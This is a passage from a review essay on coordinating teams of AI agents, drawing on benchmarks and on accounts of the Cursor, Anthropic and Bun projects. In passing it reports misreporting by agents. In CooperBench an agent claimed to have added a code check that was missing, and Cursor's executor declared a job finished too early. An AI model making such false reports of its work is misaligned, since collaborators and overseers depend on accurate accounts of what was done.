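The difference between an orchestrated team and a single agent includes both the effect of using several agents and the effect of putting one in charge. On the finance questions, orchestrated teams beat single agents by 0.282 in accuracy. Teams of peers with nobody in charge beat single agents by 0.260, or 92% of that gain. The remaining 0.022 is about ten more correct answers out of 450, since nine models each answered 50 questions.

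On the other benchmarks, orchestrated teams did slightly better than teams of peers at fixing software and worse on the remaining four. Finance Agent therefore provides good evidence for using several agents but little for using an orchestrator.

Dividing the work may not account for all of the gain, because three agents may find more than one does even if they search for the same things. Kim and colleagues describe the independent teams as an ensemble, which usually means several attempts at the same problem, and these teams still reached about 0.55 on the finance questions. To isolate the value of dividing the work, researchers would have to compare three agents that each take a separate part of a question with three that each attempt all of it.

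Orchestrators seem to have helped combine the results. Teams with an orchestrator omitted established information at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 11.2% for peers who debated each other and 24.1% for independent agents. The rates of logical contradictions were 9.1%, 11.5% and 16.8%, respectively. This fits the idea that an integrator is useful because it sees several pieces at once, but debate among peers achieved much of the same reduction.

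The orchestrator also didn't have to be the stronger model. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company on the web research tasks. With OpenAI's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 0.21 and the reverse scored 0.19. With Anthropic's, the scores were 0.42 and 0.37, and with Google's, 0.23 and 0.18. These gaps are small for 100 tasks. Workers also find most of the information in research tasks, whereas an orchestrator that has to choose between two software designs may need to be more capable.

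### Doubts about the budgets and the error rates

Kim and colleagues write that every design had the same total budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and orchestrated teams 27.7, so these figures imply about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent and 170 for an orchestrated team. If that is right, the teams' losses on PlanCraft partly reflect how little reasoning each agent could do. A company that gives every agent a full budget might see smaller losses.

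But other figures in the paper don't fit an equal budget. The settings allow a single agent ten steps and an orchestrated team 45 (three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds). Orchestrated teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents but less than a third as much success per token, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If the teams had more computation, that may explain some of their gain on the finance questions. Their losses on PlanCraft would then be harder to attribute to too little computation.

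Kim and colleagues reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for orchestrated teams. These figures, drawn from the agents' working records, estimate the extra work caused by failures to coordinate, not the increase in wrong answers. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. In their statistical model, error amplification did not significantly predict performance by itself once they accounted for the other measures of coordination.

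### Predicting the best design

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their results that predicts performance from the model, the task and the design of the agent system. It explained 37.3% of the variation in results not used to fit it. A simpler equation, based only on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%, so the details of how the agents coordinated added little to the prediction.

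The full equation did better at ranking designs, picking the best one for 87% of the configurations held back from fitting, compared with 20% for random choice. These configurations came from the same six benchmarks as those used for fitting, so an equation could do well by capturing which designs suited each benchmark. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it did not predict success rates well on a benchmark left out of the fitting.

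The equation's predictions were also wrong for newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on the web research tasks, and the equation predicted that the hybrid design would do best with all three. Instead, peers and the orchestrated team tied for first with GPT-5.2, peers did best with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the orchestrated team did best with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

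The best-supported pattern is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. The three newer models partly fit this pattern. GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 alone and 0.48 in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 0.34 to 0.48. On Workbench, though, teams of peers still beat the single-agent average of 0.629.

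Chance can also create such a pattern, because a single agent's unusually low score makes the team's gain look large. This matters most on the software and command-line benchmarks, where each configuration had only 20 tasks and the margin of error was typically about 20 percentage points either way. As models improve, single agents should pass the 45% mark on more tasks, but researchers can also choose harder tasks, so the threshold doesn't imply that teams will become useless.

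### Between full control and none

A design can fall between a central orchestrator and a network of peers. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested fifteen settings on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a central controller planned the whole task, chose workers and reviewed their work. At 1, the task went to a network of agents that each decided whether to do it, split it or pass it on.

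In the 13 settings between these extremes, a coordinator divided the task, sent each piece at random to either the central controller or the network, and combined the results. The pieces were small at settings up to 0.5 and larger above that. Within each half of the scale, the coordinator sent more pieces to the network at higher settings. Every setting used the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the same five agents.

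Peng and colleagues tested agents on five sets of reasoning questions. They used one set, MMLU-Pro, twice, with agents that had practiced on different material each time. An intermediate setting scored best in five of the six cases.

That count is less impressive than it sounds. If all fifteen settings were equally good and only chance separated them, an intermediate setting would come out best 13 times in 15, or in an average of 5.2 out of six cases. The number of the 13 intermediate settings that beat both extremes is more informative.

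| Questions | Central control | Network | Average of the 13 | Best of the 13 | Number beating both extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 0.217 | 0.953 | 0.824 | 0.887 | 0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.619 | 0.481 | 0.609 | 0.667 | 3 |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on BBH | 0.662 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.856 | 2 |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 0.705 | 0.643 | 0.817 | 0.848 | 12 |
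| R-Bench-T (graduate-level questions) | 0.558 | 0.554 | 0.694 | 0.730 | 13 |
| SMFR (reasoning questions) | 0.243 | 0.042 | 0.375 | 0.411 | 13 |

Picking the best of 13 could easily explain the results for AIME and the first MMLU-Pro case, where the average intermediate setting did worse than one of the extremes. It can't explain the last three rows, in which all or nearly all of the intermediate settings did better.

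Even there, mixing central and local control may not explain the gains. The best setting for SMFR sent almost every piece to the central controller. A setting that sent every small piece to the network also beat both extremes in the last three rows. In these settings, a coordinator divides the question beforehand and combines the answers afterward, while the two extremes skip both steps. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that mixing caused the gains, and that they can't isolate the effect of dividing the work because the system also changed how it executed and combined the work.

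Some of the extreme scores are also suspiciously low. On BBH, central control scored 0.217 with whole questions but 0.750 when nearly all of them were split into small pieces. The original systems may have had trouble with something simple, such as the format of the final answer, which the coordinator's last step could have corrected. A single agent answering the same questions would have been a useful comparison, but Peng and colleagues report results only for teams.

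### Code changes that affect each other

Exam questions don't test reciprocal interdependence well, because changing one part of an answer rarely forces a change in another. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore had two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. In one example, both agents had to change how a program saved images, one to make the images editable and the other to add a backup.

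The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could send each other messages at any time. Software then merged their changes and ran tests for both features. The benchmark has 652 such tasks. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

The pair's main disadvantage was that each agent initially saw only its own feature's description and later couldn't see the other's code. The limit on actions doesn't explain the loss. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair had up to 200, and Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit.

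Messages between agents made conflicting edits less common, especially when the agents gave specific files and line numbers, but didn't significantly increase the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code would use. In coordination theory's terms, they had managed the shared file but not the fit between their results, so their changes merged without a conflict but failed the tests.

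The agents also failed to use what they were told. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts and classified 42% as failures of expectation, in which one agent had explained its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Another 32% were broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check to the code and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing. Its partner couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code and had relied on the promise. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions.

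These results are evidence against the idea that copies coordinate easily because they think alike. Under epistemic interdependence, an agent must predict what its partner will do in a particular case, and general knowledge of programming isn't enough for that. Pairs did better when they made exact commitments, such as who would edit which lines.

Larger groups succeeded less often on 46 tasks, with the success rate falling from 68.6% for two agents to 46.5% for three and 30.0% for four. If each new agent brought another feature, some of this decline would happen even without conflicts, because more features have to work at once. A success rate of 68.6% for two features corresponds to about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so coordination probably became harder as well.

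### Does a lead help newer models?

Khatua and colleagues' main comparison had no orchestrator, so it couldn't show whether one would have prevented the failures. *Relic* (2026) reports later runs on the same benchmark with a newer model, GPT-5.5. Two peers still did worse than a single agent given both features, but a team with a lead did better than the single agent. This matches the prediction for reciprocal work.

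The team with a lead also had a shared record of its tasks and a scratchpad, so shared information alone might explain the difference, without the lead's authority. *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan physical tasks together, found that teams coordinated better when they could combine everyone's information before acting. When they couldn't, exchanging messages recovered only part of the loss. Researchers could separate the effects of authority and shared information on CooperBench by testing two peers who have the shared record but no lead, and another team that has a lead but no record.

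*CoCoBench* also suggests that better models' success rates fall less as teams grow. The average success rate across all models fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The rate for InternVL3.5-8B, a small model, fell from 16.9% to 7.7%, while the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. A design that fails with one generation of models may therefore work with the next.

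Another solution is to divide the code so that agents seldom affect each other. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system called Co-Coder that treats dividing a task as a graph partitioning problem. Co-Coder reportedly improved accuracy, cost and speed when few dependencies ran between agents. Like other forms of modular design, this approach is limited by the need to know the dependencies before dividing the work.

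### A task graph that agents can revise

When agents discover dependencies during the work, they need a way to change the plan. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) presents LATTE, a system that lets them do this. A lead agent divides the job into subtasks and records which must finish before others can begin. Workers can claim any subtask that is ready. If a worker finds something missing, it can propose a new subtask, and the lead decides whether to add it.

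For the museum's app, a worker building the browsing page might discover that many photographs have no names. The worker could propose a subtask for recording streets, and the page would then wait for that subtask to finish. The lead can also take back stalled work or ask for a result to be checked. The lead sees the plan and the workers' messages, but not everything the workers did. This resembles a flash organization, whose members could propose changes for someone above them to approve.

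Mieczkowski and colleagues compared LATTE with four other designs, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. One kept LATTE's first plan but did not allow revisions. Another had a lead that assigned tasks to four workers, and a third had five peers. The fourth, MetaGPT, used fixed roles such as product manager and engineer. Each design attempted three jobs, ten times per job with each model, for a total of 300 trials. The figures below cover trials that finished.

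| | LATTE | Fixed plan | Lead and workers | Peers | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, data analysis | 96% | 88% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| Accuracy, debugging | 100% | 44% | 90% | 100% | 32% |
| Accuracy, extending a library | 40% | 40% | 23% | 27% | 6% |
| Average tokens | 148,000 | 297,000 | 379,000 | 419,000 | 397,000 |
| Average minutes | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 11.5 |

The comparison with the fixed plan comes closest to testing the value of changing a plan during the work. The two designs were equally accurate at extending the library, where the instructions listed every required function in advance. They differed most in debugging, where fixing one fault can reveal another. Galbraith's theory would predict this pattern, because a plan made beforehand is good enough only when the work brings few surprises.

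LATTE's advantage over peers was mainly efficiency. Its average accuracy was about 80%, compared with 74% for peers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Both fixed every bug, but peers used 792,000 tokens on that job, while LATTE used 227,000. Across the three jobs, peers overwrote each other's earlier work an average of 35.4 times per trial, compared with 4.3 times for LATTE. Having a lead did not by itself prevent this, since the team with a lead and workers averaged 22.8 overwrites.

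Mieczkowski and colleagues changed several things at once when they added the graph. LATTE's workers received less irrelevant information, could claim tasks themselves and stayed inactive when they had nothing to do, and any of these changes could have saved tokens. Still, adding a new subtask was the most common operation, and leads took back stalled work in 36% of trials, which suggests that revising the graph itself helped.

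The experiment also doesn't show that a team was better than a single agent, because none of its five designs used an agent working alone. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that planning may take more work than it saves on short or simple jobs. In CooperBench, one agent assigned both features did much better than two peers, which is a further reason to include a single agent in the comparison.

### Fixed goals

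All these experiments judged the result by a fixed standard, such as a correct answer or a set of tests, so they are better evidence about work with linked parts than about work with unclear goals. LATTE's agents learned more about the code as they worked, but the purpose of the code did not change.

Some researchers are moving toward more open-ended projects. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) introduces MSEval, which tests whether a team of agents can start from a set of requirements, divide the work, deploy a complete system and improve it after feedback. This is closer to the museum's app, although somebody has already written the requirements. A harder test would begin with a vague request and a client who learns what they want only after seeing a draft. Researchers could then compare a team in which only the orchestrator talks to the client with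 a team of peers who can all talk to the client, and count how often each team keeps building something the client no longer wants.

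## Large projects run by many AI agents

The largest agent projects come from companies that build or sell AI agents, and most of what is known about these projects comes from the companies' own accounts. These accounts can give more detail about failures than a benchmark score, but the companies choose which runs to describe and usually change several things between runs.

### The dispute of June 2025

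In June 2025, two companies published seemingly opposite advice within a day of each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature of the company's assistant, Claude, that answers research questions. A lead agent plans the search, saves the plan and starts subagents, typically three to five. They search at the same time and report back to the lead, which decides whether to start another round. A separate agent then adds the citations.

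On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. In one example, the task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched sequentially and failed. This is pooled work, since finding one company's board members doesn't depend on finding another's.

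Anthropic's teams also use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem, so the 90.2% gain can't be credited to the lead's coordination.

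In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) advised developers to use a single agent that works through a job in order. Yan works at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. In his example, two subagents build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One builds the background and the other builds the bird. The first may misread its instructions and produce scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. Even if both read the original request, they may choose different visual styles, because neither can see the other's work. Yan argued that "actions carry implicit decisions" and that these decisions can conflict. Soylent's two editors had the same problem with one sentence.

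The two companies disagreed less than their advice suggests. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks had fewer parts that agents could do in parallel than research did, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan accepted subagents that only answered a well-defined question. The difference is mostly between reading and writing. Reading a web page doesn't change it, but writing can make what another agent has read out of date.

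Even separate searches must be divided carefully. When Anthropic's lead agent gave the short instruction to research "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic had the lead agent specify each subagent's objective, output format, sources and boundaries. Early versions had also sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules about effort, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

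### One writer and several advisers

By April 2026 Yan had partly changed his position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reported that Cognition now used several agents on the same code, usually with only one writing it while the others reviewed it or gave advice. On average, a review agent found two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposed, and about 58% of them were severe.

The review agent worked best when it shared no context with the coding agent beforehand, although Yan had earlier advised developers to share as much as possible. He suggests that a reviewer without that context has to reason from the code itself and can question assumptions the coder accepted. Models also tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. Agents writing parts that must fit together need to know what the others have decided, but a reviewer may do better without that knowledge.

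Cognition had also begun to let one Devin manage others on larger jobs. These managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and to assume that the agents they managed had information those agents lacked. Yan still considered networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction". His list of open problems included how an agent's discovery should change the work of the other agents under the same manager.

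### Cursor's browser

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI agents, tried several ways of organizing its agents while they built a web browser. Lin gave a first account in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 and later described the designs in more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

| Design | Who planned | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents with a shared status file | Each agent for itself | Twenty agents did the work of one to three, and none took on hard tasks |
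| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner, before each round | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan couldn't adapt during a round |
| Executor and workers | The executor, continuously | It stopped starting workers, did their work itself and declared the job finished too early |
| Planners, subplanners and workers | Each planner for its own part | Some errors and overlapping edits, which Cursor accepted |

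In the first design, agents had to lock the status file before changing it, and they often kept the lock too long or never released it. Removing the locks reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes. The second design had the weakness of any fixed workflow. The third gave one agent too many duties, like Galbraith's overloaded manager.

The final design divided those duties. A planner at the top was responsible for the whole request and could give parts of it to subplanners, which could divide them again. Each worker had its own copy of the code and didn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finished, it reported its result, concerns and unexpected findings to its planner, so the planner could change its plan.

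Cursor also tried an integrator that checked and merged every worker's changes, but it became a bottleneck. An integrator that needs one minute per change can handle 60 an hour, and Cursor's system peaked at about 1,000 an hour. Cursor removed the integrator and let workers resolve their own conflicts. It also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one small mistake could send many agents to fix the same thing.

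The agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. Lin says the system needed no intervention once it started, but people changed the instructions between runs. Agents told to implement the web's technical specifications spent time on features that few sites use. Nobody had mentioned speed, and the agents gave it too little weight until people added explicit instructions and time limits. Lin blamed the specification for an early version whose architecture couldn't grow into a full browser. He later wrote that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

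### A database from a manual

For its next large test, Cursor chose a goal that was already described in detail. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the company gave its agents the 835-page manual of SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked them to rebuild the program in the language Rust. They had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor then graded the results with millions of database queries that the agents never saw.

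It compared the system from earlier in the year with a new one, using four combinations of models. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the suite and the old one between 11% and 77%. The new system eventually passed the whole suite with all four combinations.

The old system's main problem was that different planners made the same decision separately. With Grok 4.5, the old system split the database into 54 packages, three of them for SQL, the database query language. The new system used nine packages. Its planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches decided the same question. They recorded their decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciled contradictions between them.

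Cursor also changed how agents handled conflicting edits. In January, Lin had written that workers could resolve these themselves. By July he reported that they tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, so a neutral agent now settled conflicts. That agent did part of the integrator's old job, but not every change had to wait for it. The old system with Grok 4.5 had more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

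Another mechanism let agents coordinate through the code. An agent could change a central part of the program outside its own task if it left a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old design then failed to compile, and the agent working on that code would find the comment and adapt. Nobody had to keep a list of who needed to know about a change. At the company Crowston studied, such lists missed some programmers.

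Because Cursor introduced many changes together, the comparison can't show which ones mattered. It also compares one team of agents with another, so it doesn't show that a team was better than a single agent. The cost figures suggest that planning needed a more capable model than carrying out the plan. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper model Composer 2.5 as worker, the database cost $1,339, of which the workers accounted for only $411. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, it cost $10,565. Cursor has an interest in this result, since it sells access to its own model.

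### A compiler without an orchestrator

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 at Anthropic wrote a compiler without an orchestrator. The compiler turns code in the language C into instructions a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

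Each of Carlini's agents chose its own next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem, and claimed it by adding a small file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system made the second choose another. Agents merged their own changes. This resembles Cursor's first design, which failed, but Carlini's agents didn't have to queue for one shared file. They also used a different model and had test suites that showed them what was still wrong, so we can't tell from the two accounts which difference mattered.

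While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could easily choose a different one to work on. But the Linux kernel was a single large test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, and did no better than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His software compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files.

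Suppose there are 1,000 files, the new compiler miscompiles ten of them, and each file has a 5% chance of going to the new compiler. In about 60% of trials, the new compiler will receive none of those ten files. Of the trials that fail, nearly four in five will include exactly one of them, so different agents will usually be working on different faults. But if a fault appears only when the new compiler handles two particular files, it will receive both in only about one trial in 400. Carlini needed an additional method to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

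Carlini therefore managed the agents largely through tests. He found test suites, wrote new tests when he saw agents making mistakes, and added stricter checks when new features kept breaking old ones. He also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or criticizing the design.

The compiler still had serious limits. It relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. According to Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed by the code. Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates coding.

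### Porting Bun

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to rewrite Bun, an existing program that runs JavaScript code. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025 and makes the model he used.

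Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from one language into the other. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, and agents added a table showing how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Within about two minutes, agents were interfering with each other. They shared one working copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded every agent's unfinished changes. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude add a rule against such commands and then divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy.

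At least two agents looked for faults in the code each writing agent produced. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. Agents translated the files quickly, but none of the new code worked at first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the later stages, in which agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through Bun's tests. The port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

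The work ran through about 50 workflows, or loops of writing, reviewing and fixing. Sumner watched them for most of the 11 days. When he saw a recurring mistake, he had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. He could supervise so many agents partly because the port kept Bun's architecture, which already specified how the parts fitted together, as design rules do.

### Tests in place of a manager

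| Project | Who divided the work | What specified the goal | What settled conflicts | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Planner agents | Instructions and web standards | Workers merged their own changes | Revised the instructions between runs |
| Cursor's database | Planner agents | SQLite's manual | A neutral agent and shared design documents | Designed the system and reviewed the results |
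| Anthropic's compiler | Each agent chose a task | Test suites and GCC | Agents merged their own changes | Built the tests and assigned some special roles |
| Bun | Sumner's workflows, following the existing files | The old program and its tests | Rules, separate copies and reviews | Set the translation rules and corrected the workflows |

In every case, people had already decided much of what the result should do. A good test suite can then do part of a manager's work. Each failing test is a task that an agent can pick up, and an old test that starts failing shows that a change has broken another part. Bun's suite contained about a million checks and was written in TypeScript, so it could test both the Zig and Rust versions.

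The database project shows that agents can also work from a detailed description without seeing the final tests. But SQLite's manual describes a finished program, whose developers had already decided what it should do in thousands of situations. The museum's app has neither a manual nor an earlier version, so agents could write tests for browsing by family, pass them all and still build the wrong app.

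Tests also miss qualities that nobody has thought to measure. With Fable 5 as planner, both of Cursor's systems eventually passed the whole suite, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. The shorter program would probably be easier to maintain, which the tests did not measure. Carlini warned that people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done.

Yan argued that the browser and compiler demonstrations had a simple, checkable measure of success that most real software lacks. Builders have good reason to choose such projects, because they can tell whether the agents are making progress. The successes therefore provide little evidence about whether agents would succeed or fail at vague projects. The browser had the loosest goal of the four projects and the most trouble with its instructions. That fits the explanation based on specification, although Cursor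 also had better models and a better system by the time it built the database.

### Why agent teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied the records, or traces, of seven agent systems working on more than 200 tasks to find the causes of failure. They identified 14 kinds of failure and sorted them into three groups. Roughly 42% of the failures concerned specification, 37% concerned coordination between agents, and 21% concerned checking the result.

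The 42% of failures in the specification group include cases where agents disobeyed clear instructions or repeated steps they had already finished, so vague goals account for only part of that figure. A single trace may contain several failures, so a count can't show which one ruined the task. The three groups are still useful for sorting the builders' reports.

| Failure | Group | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
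| Browser agents built obscure features | Specification | State the priorities |
| Research agents repeated each other's searches | Specification and coordination | Give each one clear boundaries |
| Planners designed the same component twice | Coordination | Let one planner decide, and record the decision |
| Bun's agents discarded each other's changes | Coordination | Forbid the commands |
| All the compiler agents fixed the same kernel bug | Coordination | Use GCC to separate the faults |
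| New compiler features broke old ones | Verification | Test every change |
| Cursor's executor declared the job finished too early | Verification | Divide its duties among several agents |

Only some of these remedies required an agent in charge. A rule was enough for Bun's agents, and a better test let the compiler agents work separately. Fixing Cursor's duplicated designs required someone with authority over both branches, because each planner could follow its instructions correctly and still build something another planner was already building.

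Several of these designs also rely on keeping agents apart, so that workers don't distract each other or reviewers don't adopt a writer's assumptions. Giving agents separate tasks isn't enough to do this. Bun's agents were translating different files and still interfered with each other because they shared a copy of the code.
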